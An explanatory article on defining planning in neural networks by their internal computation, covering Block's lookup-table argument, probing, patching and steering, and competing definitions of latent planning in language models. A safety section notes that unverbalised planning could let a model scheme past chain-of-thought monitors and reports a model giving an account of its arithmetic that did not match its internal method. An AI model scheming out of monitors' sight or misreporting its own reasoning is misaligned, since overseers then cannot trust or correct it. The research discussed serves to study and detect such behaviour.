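# Internal representation of future goals as a criterion for planning

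## Why define planning by what happens inside a system?

Planning ordinarily means working out which steps lead to a goal before taking them. Several neural network researchers propose testing whether a network does this by examining its internal computation. Under their proposal, a system plans if it represents a future state or output and that representation shapes the steps that lead there. A test like this is an internal criterion because it depends on internal computation, not on behaviour alone.

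A rhyming couplet shows why anyone would want one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued: "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". There are two obvious ways to arrive at such a line, as Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, point out. A writer can settle on "rabbit" first and build a line that ends there. Or the writer can improvise, putting down one sensible word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the last position, where "rabbit" and "habit" would both do. Either way the page may end up with the same seven words on it, and a reader who has only the page can't tell which happened. (Lindsey and colleagues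 went on to look inside the model.)

A good rhyme is also weak evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026), a comparison of planning across language models, notes that limited planning capacities are enough to rhyme reasonably well, and cites earlier poetry generators that did so with fairly simple tools. More generally, different processes can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so behaviour alone does not show which process a system used.

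### Block's lookup table

The best-known argument from this gap concerns intelligence, not planning. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), took aim at the view that intelligence just is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. That view is a tidied-up version of the Turing Test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block's counterexample is a machine that has the capacity and nothing else. It works like this:

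1. Fix a length for the conversation, say an hour of typing. English has a finite number of typable words, so only a finite (if enormous) number of conversations fit into the hour.
2. A very large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To keep the personality steady, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
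3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, types out its fourth sentence, and carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine answers sensibly whatever the interrogator types, so it satisfies the definition, but it only matches strings and copies them out. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the cleverness on display belongs to the programmers. If Block is right, the capacity for sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it came about. Block calls this doctrine psychologism.

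Another of Block's cases is closer to planning. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other board. On both boards, Jones makes moves that serve long and subtle plans without having any plans himself.

The lookup table example extends easily to planning. A table could pair every first line up to a certain length with a decent second line. Given the carrot line, the machine would only retrieve the matching entry, though whoever filled in the table may well have planned it. The same goes for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. A grid of fixed size allows finitely many boards, so a table could list a good solver's next move for each one. A machine following that table would solve every solvable level without computing where any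 box will end up.

The couplet table also shows that an internal criterion for planning must require more than the presence of a future output inside the system. The table's entry contains the word "rabbit" before the machine has typed "His", so in a sense the future output is already there. But if someone changes the last word of the entry to "habit", the machine still types the same six words before it. When a writer has built the line around its ending, a different ending should often lead to different words before it.

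The standard objection to Block is that no such machine could exist. Block calculates that with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences (a figure Block calls arbitrary) and a hundred sentences an hour, the list would contain 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the argument targets a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a merely possible counterexample can refute. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) developed the physical objection by calculating how much information space-time can store and transmit. Shieber found that any memorising machine would last no more than a few seconds of a Turing Test, a result summarised in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

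Block's reply holds if the question is what planning *is*. But when we ask what an actual network does, Shieber's calculation rules out a complete table for open-ended conversation, and good behaviour over a wide range of inputs is real evidence that the network isn't using one. Such behaviour could still come from tricks that need less storage. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father".

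Others reject the argument outright. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Even if Block's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a planner must represent its goal, so that claim needs a separate defence. Block rules out one way of producing intelligent behaviour and says explicitly that there may be many others. Martians who process information quite differently from us could still be intelligent.

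### An early version for trained networks

The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) takes a similar approach to the question of when a trained network is itself an optimizer, rather than just the product of an optimizing training process. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. According to the paper, whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure", meaning the algorithm it physically implements, and not of its input-output behaviour.

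Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm that looks for ways to do so. Its designer did the optimizing. They add that any system's behaviour maximises some objective, even if only the objective of doing exactly what it does, so the existence of such an objective is uninformative. They count planning algorithms as optimizers, but their definition is stricter than later internal criteria for planning because it requires both search and an explicit objective. They also concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective, which was their original concern.

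### What researchers hope to get from an internal criterion

The most immediate use of an internal definition is to distinguish planning from memorised answers and rules of thumb. Behavioural tests can partly do this. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a multiplication table running up to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so asking for that product can test whether a system relies on such a table. Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When its developers withheld a quarter of the game tree from training, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, which a plain table of move sequences could not have done.

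But a system can be more than a lookup table and still not plan. Yetman also discusses approximate retrieval, in which a translation program with no entry for "kitty" matches it to "kitten" because the two share letter pairs, and so produces the right French word. Heuristics generalise in much the same way. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, explain that a network could play strong chess without considering future moves. For example, it might favour knight forks, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, purely because of how they look on the board. Some Sokoban networks solve more levels when given extra computation before moving, which suggests planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, thought that complex learned heuristics might explain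 this instead, so they examined what happens inside the network.

Researchers also hope that looking inside a system will help them predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. During training, the agent would make the same moves whether its objective was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it would go to different places depending on which objective it had. If researchers could identify the objective from the agent's computation, they would know where it would go before running the experiment.

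Knowing which future moves a system represents may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, on puzzles where its network finds the winning move partway through its computation but outputs a different one. The network represented the right future moves, but a learned preference for safe play overrode them, so a prediction based only on those representations would have been wrong in all of these puzzles. When the researchers counteracted that preference, the network solved 71.7% of them.

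The third reason is safety. Language models often write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read, but the monitor can't detect a plan that the model doesn't write down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that such unverbalised planning could let a model scheme without alerting anyone. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't reliably solve this problem. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, they found that one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out that it ends in 5. Asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The case is harmless and the model is old and small, but a reader could not have detected the mismatch from the text of the answer.

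### How to look inside a network

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, using weights set during training, and the last layer's numbers determine the output. The numbers the network computes along the way for a given input are called its activations. Leela's network, for example, represents each of the 64 squares of the chessboard with 768 numbers, updates them over 15 layers, and outputs a probability for every legal move.

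A language model produces text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or symbols such as a line break. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. So when Claude 3.5 Haiku has processed the carrot line and produces "His", the word "rabbit" won't appear for another six words. If the model has already chosen it, that choice must be represented in the activations. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so something computed at the line break can still affect the end of the line.

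Raw activations are hard to interpret, partly because a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that each respond to one recognisable concept. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Features for Texas became active while the model computed the answer, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "Texas".

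A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one particular piece of information from activations. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether a Sokoban network represents, for each square of the grid, which way the next box to leave that square will go. There are five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Their simplest probe takes the 32 activations *g* that one layer of the network holds for the square and computes a score for each answer *k*,

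*l<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *g*,

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is a list of 32 learned weights. That makes 160 weights in all, too few for the probe to work out much by itself. As a check, the team also trained probes on the raw picture of the board, and these did far worse. Information that a probe can recover is decodable. The network may still make no use of it, as Hanna and Ameisen stress, and for that question researchers have to interfere with the computation.

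One way is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a run on another input. Jenner and colleagues illustrate it with a chess puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They run Leela on this board and on a slightly altered copy with a different best move. Then they run the original board again, but at one layer they overwrite the activations for a single square with those from the altered board. When that square is h4 and the layer is in the middle of the network, Leela assigns the knight move a lower probability. The knight doesn't move to h4, so the original activations there must have held other information that Leela used to choose the move, presumably about the rook.

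Steering, by contrast, needs no second board or sentence to copy from at the moment of the intervention. It adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *h* is the original activation, *v* the direction and *α* the strength, negative for suppression. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and turned up features for California. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer runs through a representation of the state, and that the model has not simply memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair.

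None of these methods comes close to showing everything that happens inside a system. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their feature-tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

### Goal state, plan, look-ahead and search

Researchers use "planning" for several different things that might happen in those activations. The chess puzzle and the couplet can show how these things differ.

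| Term | Meaning | In the chess puzzle | In the couplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | The future situation or output that earlier steps serve to bring about | Black's king in checkmate | "rabbit" at the end of the line |
| Plan | A represented sequence of future steps leading to a goal state | Knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4 | The words from "His" to "rabbit", represented before the model writes them |
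| Look-ahead | Representing future moves and using them to choose the present one | Playing the knight move because of the rook move it makes possible | Writing "like" because a comparison can end in "rabbit" |
| Search | Generating and comparing several possible courses of action before choosing | Weighing the knight move and its consequences against other first moves | Weighing a line that ends in "rabbit" against one that ends in "habit" |

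A system can have a goal state without a plan, like a poet who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" but has no idea yet how to get there. It can also look ahead without searching, like a chess player who sees one promising line, follows it to checkmate and plays it. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, and say they did not test whether it compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the network does consider more than one sequence of moves.

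Whether a system counts as planning depends on the definition chosen. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts under their influence. A language model that represented "rabbit" at the line break and wrote towards it, without considering any other ending, would not meet this definition. It would also fall outside Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because it would not have searched among alternatives. It could still meet a criterion that requires only an internal representation of a goal that influences the words leading up to it.

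## What definitions have been proposed?

Since 2025, researchers have proposed at least six definitions of planning that depend on what happens inside a network. The definitions differ in what the system has to represent and what the representation has to do. Under the weakest, a model plans if a probe can read something about a later output from the model's earlier activations, while the strongest requires an agent to form sequences of actions and judge them by their predicted consequences.

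Four small cases, all from Hanna and Ameisen, help to tell the definitions apart:

- A model outputs the same token every time.
- A model counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.
- A model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin".
- A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and continues "an accountant".

The model that repeats one token and the model that counts don't seem to be planning. The accountant sentence is harder to judge. To choose "an" over "a" reliably, the model needs some information about a noun it hasn't written yet.

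### Reading a later output from earlier activations

The weakest internal definition asks only whether a later output is decodable. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, gave it a formal version. A model reads a prompt *x* and writes a response *y*. A rule *g* picks out some attribute of the response, such as its length or the animal that appears in a story. The team records the activations *H<sub>x</sub>* that the model computes for the prompt, before it has written anything, and trains a probe *p* to predict the attribute from them:

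*p*(*H<sub>x</sub>*) → *g*(*y*)

Dong and colleagues conclude that the model exhibits response planning if the predictions are "non-trivial". They also require the attribute to be global, meaning that the first token of the response doesn't already determine it. For multiple-choice questions, for instance, they tell the model to explain itself before giving its answer.

Some of the chosen attributes don't fit the word "planning" well, such as whether the model's answer to a hard question matches the answer key. If a probe can predict from the prompt activations that the model will get the question wrong, the definition counts this as planning, even though a confused student can be predictably wrong without having planned it.

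Hanna and Ameisen object that defining planning by decodability applies the label too broadly. They understand planning as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal, and say that most earlier work on language models looked inside the models for the goal but not for the reasoning. They argue that if planning is a mechanism, its definition should make causal claims that researchers can check. Dong and colleagues partly agree, noting in their discussion of earlier work that language models' activations encode more information than the models actively use.

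*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) defines "latent planning capability" by task performance rather than by what happens inside the model. Its models read a description of a graph with a start node and a target node, and must answer with a single node, which leaves no room to write out any reasoning. A model has the capability at a given depth if it beats random guessing by a statistically significant margin, however small. This is a usable measure of what a model can do, but Block's objection applies fully, since a large enough lookup table of graphs and answers would pass.

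### Requiring the representation to affect the output

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give decodable information and causally active information separate names. They study couplets in which the first line ends in a word *r*<sub>1</sub>, such as "fright", and the second should end in a rhyme *r*<sub>2</sub>, such as "night". Let *h<sub>ℓ,i</sub>* be the activations after layer *ℓ* at position *i*, where position 0 is the line break between the two lines. Their definitions are then:

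- The model has a planning-compatible representation at (*i*, *ℓ*) if a probe can decode *r*<sub>2</sub> from *h<sub>ℓ,i</sub>* substantially better at position *i* than at other positions.
- The pair (*i*, *ℓ*) is a causally active planning site if replacing *h<sub>ℓ,i</sub>* with the activations from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme.

Even the weaker notion is stricter than plain decodability, because it requires the information to be more concentrated at some positions than at others. Neither definition gives a threshold for "substantially".

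A causally active planning site may involve very little planning. A model could write its second line with no regard for the rhyme and only at the last word use "fright" to find a match. If a researcher replaces the activations at "fright" with those from a line ending in "fear", the model rhymes with "fear" instead. The position of "fright" therefore meets the definition, even though the model improvised the rhyme. In the earliest layers, the replacement does little more than edit a word of the prompt. A site at the line break is stronger evidence of planning, because a line break has no sound of its own and the model must have moved the rhyme information there.

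Ma and Rui point out that the evidence is limited even at the line break. A probe might succeed there just because the model attends from the line break to the rhyme word, even if no later computation uses the result. Patching addresses that problem, but they leave open the possibility that the activations influence the output only when a researcher artificially inserts them.

### Requiring it to shape the words in between

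The improvising model's activations at "fright" affect the final word but not the words leading up to it. Three of the definitions require an effect on those words, though they differ in what kind of effect is enough.

Nainani and colleagues define planning in terms of individual features, which they find with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations into features. Under their definition, a model that is about to produce a token *y<sub>n</sub>* is planning for a later token *y<sub>m</sub>* that it goes on to write if some feature *f*, at layer *l* and an earlier position *t*, passes two tests.

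The team calls one of them future-token encoding. Each feature has a direction *W<sub>l</sub>*[*f*] in the activations. The team multiplies this direction by the matrix that the model uses at its last step to turn activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The feature encodes *y<sub>m</sub>* if *y<sub>m</sub>* is among the *K* highest-scoring tokens.

The other test, precursor influence, is causal. The researchers steer against the feature, subtracting *αW<sub>l</sub>*[*f*] from the activations at that layer and position, and have the model write the text again from there. For some strength *α* > 0, three changes must follow:

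1. The next token, *y<sub>n</sub>*, changes.
2. At least one of the tokens between *y<sub>n</sub>* and *y<sub>m</sub>* changes.
3. The later token *y<sub>m</sub>* disappears from the output.

Nainani and colleagues use the two tests to sort features into four classes:

| Class | What puts a feature in it |
|---|---|
| Planning | It passes both tests for a token that is absent from the prompt |
| Improvisation | It encodes *y<sub>m</sub>* but has a causal effect only at the position just before *y<sub>m</sub>* |
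| Neither | It encodes no future token, though it may still matter for grammar or formatting |
| Can't say | The prompt already contains *y<sub>m</sub>*, or *y<sub>m</sub>* ties with another future token in the feature's ranking, or suppressing the feature reduces the output to nonsense |

The rule about the prompt exists because a feature for a word the model has already read may just reflect attention to that word. The rule about nonsense addresses a standard problem in steering experiments. If the output becomes nonsense, the planned word disappears too, and the researchers can't tell whether they removed a plan or broke the model.

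The team says the definitions are incomplete and lists their working assumptions. One is that a feature is "related to" whatever tokens it promotes. This assumption is shaky because the researchers found features that passed both tests even though only one of their top ten tokens was a future token and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. Another is that planning for a later token always affects the tokens in between, so the definitions exclude any plan that leaves those tokens unchanged.

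Hanna and Ameisen ask for more than a change in the intermediate words. Given an input of *n* tokens, a model plans in their sense if it has a representation of a token or concept *t* that meets two conditions:

- The forward condition: the representation causes the model to output *t* at some position *n* + *k*, with *k* > 1.
- The backward condition: the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*.

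(They call these "forward planning" and "backward planning".) Requiring *k* > 1 means that at least one other token comes before *t*. To license a word is to make it fit, as "an" does for "accountant". One way to put the backward condition in symbols is to let *c* be the words the model writes before *t*, and *c*′ the words it writes when researchers remove or replace the representation. The condition then requires that *c* and *c*′ differ and that

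*P*(*t* | *c*) > *P*(*t* | *c*′).

Nainani and colleagues' test checks only that the words differ. Suppressing "rabbit" could meet their criteria by replacing one all-purpose line with another that has a different ending. The backward condition would fail in that case, because neither line's wording is specifically suited to "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when they steered models toward a new rhyme. The words leading up to it changed but did not suit it any better.

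Neither definition is stronger in every respect. Nainani and colleagues require the next token to change, whereas the backward condition could hold for a representation that only starts to affect the output three words later.

Hanna and Ameisen say the backward condition is the harder of the two to measure, because it's difficult to establish that a context licenses one specific word when it may license many. They also recognise that looking for a particular output word will miss some cases, since a hidden goal might drive a model's behaviour without ever producing a token that reveals it. For such cases they suggest starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the model.

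*What's the plan?* uses the same two terms but defines them differently. The authors, Maar, Paperno, McDougall and Nanda, give four definitions:

- Forward planning is the creation, at earlier positions, of representations that encode properties of one or more goal tokens at later positions.
- Backward planning is the use of those representations in generating the tokens before the goal.
- Planning is implicit if the representations are hidden activations, and explicit if the model writes them out, for example in a chain of thought.
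- Planning is successful if the representations causally contribute to the goal tokens and the intermediate tokens make the goal tokens more likely.

In *What's the plan?*, "forward planning" requires only that the model encode something about the goal, so it is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition, which requires the representation to cause the output. "Successful planning" adds the causal requirement and comes close to Hanna and Ameisen's full definition. Separating the two has the advantage of allowing for plans that fail. A model might choose a rhyme, write toward it, and end up with a line that the rhyme doesn't fit. *What's the plan?* counts this as unsuccessful planning. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, it isn't planning at all if the intended word never appears, which is strange because human plans often fail.

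The goal can also be broader than one word. In the rhyming experiments, it is usually a rhyme family, such as the words ending in -ick. One model, given a line ending in "brick", wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". To test for successful backward planning, the researchers remove the first line and the word "trick", then have the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model chose those words to set up an -ick rhyme, they should lead to any -ick word more often than lines written for other rhymes do. This is a practical way to compare *P*(*t* | *c*) with *P*(*t* | *c*′).

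### Requiring the agent to evaluate its plans

Bush and colleagues come to the question from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring reward. Researchers in that field usually say that an agent plans when it consults an explicit model of its environment and picks the actions with the best predicted long-run consequences. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues study has no explicit model of this kind, so the usual definition would have ruled it out before anyone looked inside. They therefore require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions somehow, and they keep the rest. For each part of the resulting definition, they say what evidence they would look for:

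| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent forms plans | Its activations represent its likely future actions or their effects on the environment |
| It evaluates them by predicting their consequences | It avoids bad plans or improves them |
| They influence how it acts | Changing the represented plan changes its behaviour accordingly |

In practice, the represented plan looks more like a map than a timed list of moves. For each square, the researchers look for the direction of the next push off it and the direction in which the agent will next step onto it. Together, these directions trace routes across the board.

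Bush and colleagues call this a pragmatic characterisation and defend it by comparing it with older definitions. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state. They also quote a neuroscience definition from *Planning in the brain* by Mattar and Lengyel (2022), a review of how brains do and don't plan, which describes planning as selecting an action or sequence of actions by "the desirability of their outcomes". Bush and colleagues call that definition very similar to their own, and both depend on evaluation. But Mattar and Lengyel allow for the choice of a single action, so an animal that weighed up where one move would take it could be planning in their sense without forming any sequence.

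Bush and colleagues also exclude what their field calls background planning, in which an agent uses a model of its environment during training to learn better habits. By their standard, an agent that practised on thousands of imagined games and then played purely by reflex would not be planning when it played.

None of the definitions for language models requires the model to represent a sequence. Dong and colleagues require only some attribute of the response, Ma and Rui a rhyme, and Nainani and colleagues a single token. Hanna and Ameisen require a token or concept, and *What's the plan?* requires one or more goal tokens. These definitions therefore require a goal state rather than a plan, and they don't require any evaluation.

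### How the definitions judge the four cases

The table applies each definition to the four cases, with definitions about rhymes extended to other words. Hanna and Ameisen give their own verdicts on all four cases, and *What's the plan?* discusses articles like "an". The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions. Those for the Texas and accountant sentences are based on the assumption that the model represents the noun before it writes "is" or "an".

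| Definition | Same token every time | 0, 2, 4, 6 | "is Austin" | "an accountant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues: response planning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and Rui: planning-compatible representation | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ma and Rui: causally active planning site | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nainani and colleagues: planning | No | No, or can't say | No | No |
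| Hanna and Ameisen: latent planning | No | No | No | Yes |
| *What's the plan?*: successful planning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bush and colleagues: planning | No | No | No | No |

If a model outputs the same token every time, a probe can predict its hundredth token perfectly, so the model counts as a planner if decodability is enough. Hanna and Ameisen use this case against Dong and colleagues, but the model probably doesn't meet their definition, which requires the probe's success to be non-trivial. It's hard to see how it could be, since anyone who guessed that token every time would also be right. Ma and Rui's weaker notion excludes the case too, because the token is equally predictable from every position. The model also fails Nainani and colleagues' definition. Suppressing a feature at one position might change the next token, but the model would then return to its usual one, so the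 later token wouldn't disappear.

If a model that counts always starts from 0, Dong and colleagues can make the same defence. If it continues from whatever number it reads, a probe could beat guessing, but the first number of the response would determine all the others. Dong and colleagues exclude this case by requiring attributes to be global.

Ma and Rui's causal definition does worse. Suppose a researcher copies activations from a run that has reached 14 into a run that has reached 4. The model writes 16, reads its own 16, and writes 18. The replacement has changed a later output, although the model may never have represented anything beyond the next number. Nainani and colleagues' causal test could give a misleading result for the same reason. If one feature promotes both 4 and 6, suppressing it could remove the 4 and disrupt everything after it. Their rule about ties would then classify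 the feature as "can't say".

Hanna and Ameisen say that counting doesn't require planning, but whether their conditions exclude it depends on what "representation" means. When a model counting by twos has reached 2, its activations keep track of the count. That state leads it to write 4, which makes 6 the obvious continuation. If the state represents 6, it meets both conditions. The definition doesn't explain how to distinguish a state that represents 6 from one that represents 2 and merely leads to 6. *What's the plan?* largely avoids this problem by studying goal words that the immediately preceding tokens don't determine.

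A model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This satisfies the forward condition and makes "Texas" a causally active planning site. It is unclear whether the representation is also planning-compatible, because it can only be compared with one later position, the word "is", where the model is about to output the answer anyway. The backward condition fails because the model would very likely write "is" whether or not it could name the capital of Texas.

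A test based on likelihood alone would wrongly count this as planning. "Austin" is far more probable after "The capital of Texas is" than after "The capital of Texas has", but a representation of Austin didn't cause the model to write "is".

Nainani and colleagues require three changes, and this case lacks the first because the next token stays the same. It also doesn't quite fit their description of improvisation, because an improvising feature matters only just before the word it encodes, and this one already matters at "Texas". Their detection procedure would probably still label it improvisation, because the procedure gives that label to any feature that affects the later token without passing the full causal test.

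When a model writes "an accountant", its representation of the noun influences the word before it by favouring "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen call this simple planning, and *What's the plan?* likewise treats the choice of article as evidence of backward planning. If we read Nainani and colleagues' definition literally, this case doesn't count as planning, because the definition requires a change in some token between the next token and the planned one, and there is no token between "an" and "accountant". This may be an oversight, since they also say that their criteria work at any distance of one token or more.

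One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit that takes more than one token to write, in which case it is only choosing what to write next. Hanna and Ameisen respond with the sentence "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the model has to choose "is" over "are" because of the number that follows, and "is 1" is a much less plausible unit. Their reply seems right, but both examples involve agreement with the very next word, which is about the shortest plan possible.

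Nothing in the example suggests that the model also considered "a bookkeeper" and chose between the two by predicting where each would lead. Under Bush and colleagues' definition, this is a bigger obstacle to calling it planning than the length of the plan, since two words in a row could count as a sequence of actions.

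## When is a represented future used, and when is it only present?

Suppose a probe finds "rabbit" at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Under the weakest definitions, that is enough for planning. The model may indeed have chosen its ending already, but there are three duller explanations:

- **The future is predictable from the present.** Few words both rhyme with "grab it" and have anything to do with carrots, so anyone who has read the first line can guess how the second will end. Activations that merely record the first line would let a probe make the same guess.
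- **The probe does the work.** If the activations contain only "carrot" and "grab it", a large enough probe could learn to find the rhyme itself.
- **The network never uses the information.** The activations may really represent "rabbit", because rabbits and carrots so often occur together in text, while the model writes its line without any help from that representation.

### Reading ahead from a single position

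*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measures how many upcoming tokens can be read from the activations at a single layer and position of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from 2021 that is small by current standards. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues "New York City". The team took the activations at "in", where the model is about to write "New", and tried to recover "York" from them.

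Linear probes were the simplest of several methods tested for reading upcoming tokens from GPT-J's activations. In a middle layer, they predicted the token after next correctly about 20 to 30% of the time for most kinds of token. The most successful method moved the activations into a separate run of GPT-J, on an artificial ten-token prompt trained to bring out upcoming tokens, and its accuracy was more than 48%. A baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow which scored 20.1%.

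The gap between the methods shows how much depends on the reader. The trained prompt has GPT-J's own later layers to work with, and it also receives the token "New" before it has to produce "York". Some of the 48% is therefore the reader's work. Predictability matters too. When GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, the method got the following token right 26% of the time. When that probability was above 90%, it was right 95% of the time. (As Hanna and Ameisen note, Pal and colleagues don't call any of this planning.)

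Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict tokens at various distances in general text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies, in every layer of three models. Probes did far better on the rhyme word of a couplet, even though it also comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. So the couplet result would not appear in just any text. But a couplet's first line contains a strong clue to the rhyme, and most text has no comparable clue, so the rhyme word may still just be predictable from the earlier text.

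### How much of the work does the probe do?

The standard check on a probe comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). In its part-of-speech example, a probe uses activations from ELMo, an early language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned one of these labels at random to every word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a number. ELMo could not have encoded these random labels, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its label.

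They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the large one learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The same concern applies to Dong and colleagues' probes for upcoming responses, which also had a hidden layer, with up to 1,024 units. But their accuracy stopped improving between 8 and 32 units, depending on the attribute, so the probes didn't need much capacity.

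A control task for couplets could pair each first-line ending with a random word instead of a rhyme. If a probe at the line break learned those pairs nearly as well as the real rhymes, it would probably be detecting the first line's ending and outputting the word it had memorised for that ending.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to Hewitt and Liang's controls because random labels make a task quite unlike language. The control task always gives "love" the same label, even though the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. If that's right, a low control score shows that a probe is bad at memorising words. The same probe might still be good at working out grammar from context, in which case it would be computing some of the grammar itself rather than reading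 it from the model's representations.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Probes for planning need a similar check whenever the distance to the end of a line or story could predict the answer.

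### Information that a network has no use for

A selective probe is good evidence that the information is in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes a property. However, selectivity does not show whether the network uses that property.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They made a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. They trained one network on this version and another on an equally large sample of the ordinary data, then probed both for tense.

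The probes did about equally well on both networks. In one of the designs tested, accuracy was 82.9% for the network with ordinary training and 82.8% for the network whose task did not require tense, where guessing would give 50%. The team repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and got 79.5% and 78.8%. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers representing each word before training on the task began. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%.

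These networks were small, and their design predates today's language models. The problem is probably worse in large models, which learn an enormous number of associations from their training text. Any of these associations might appear in the activations during a task that doesn't need it.

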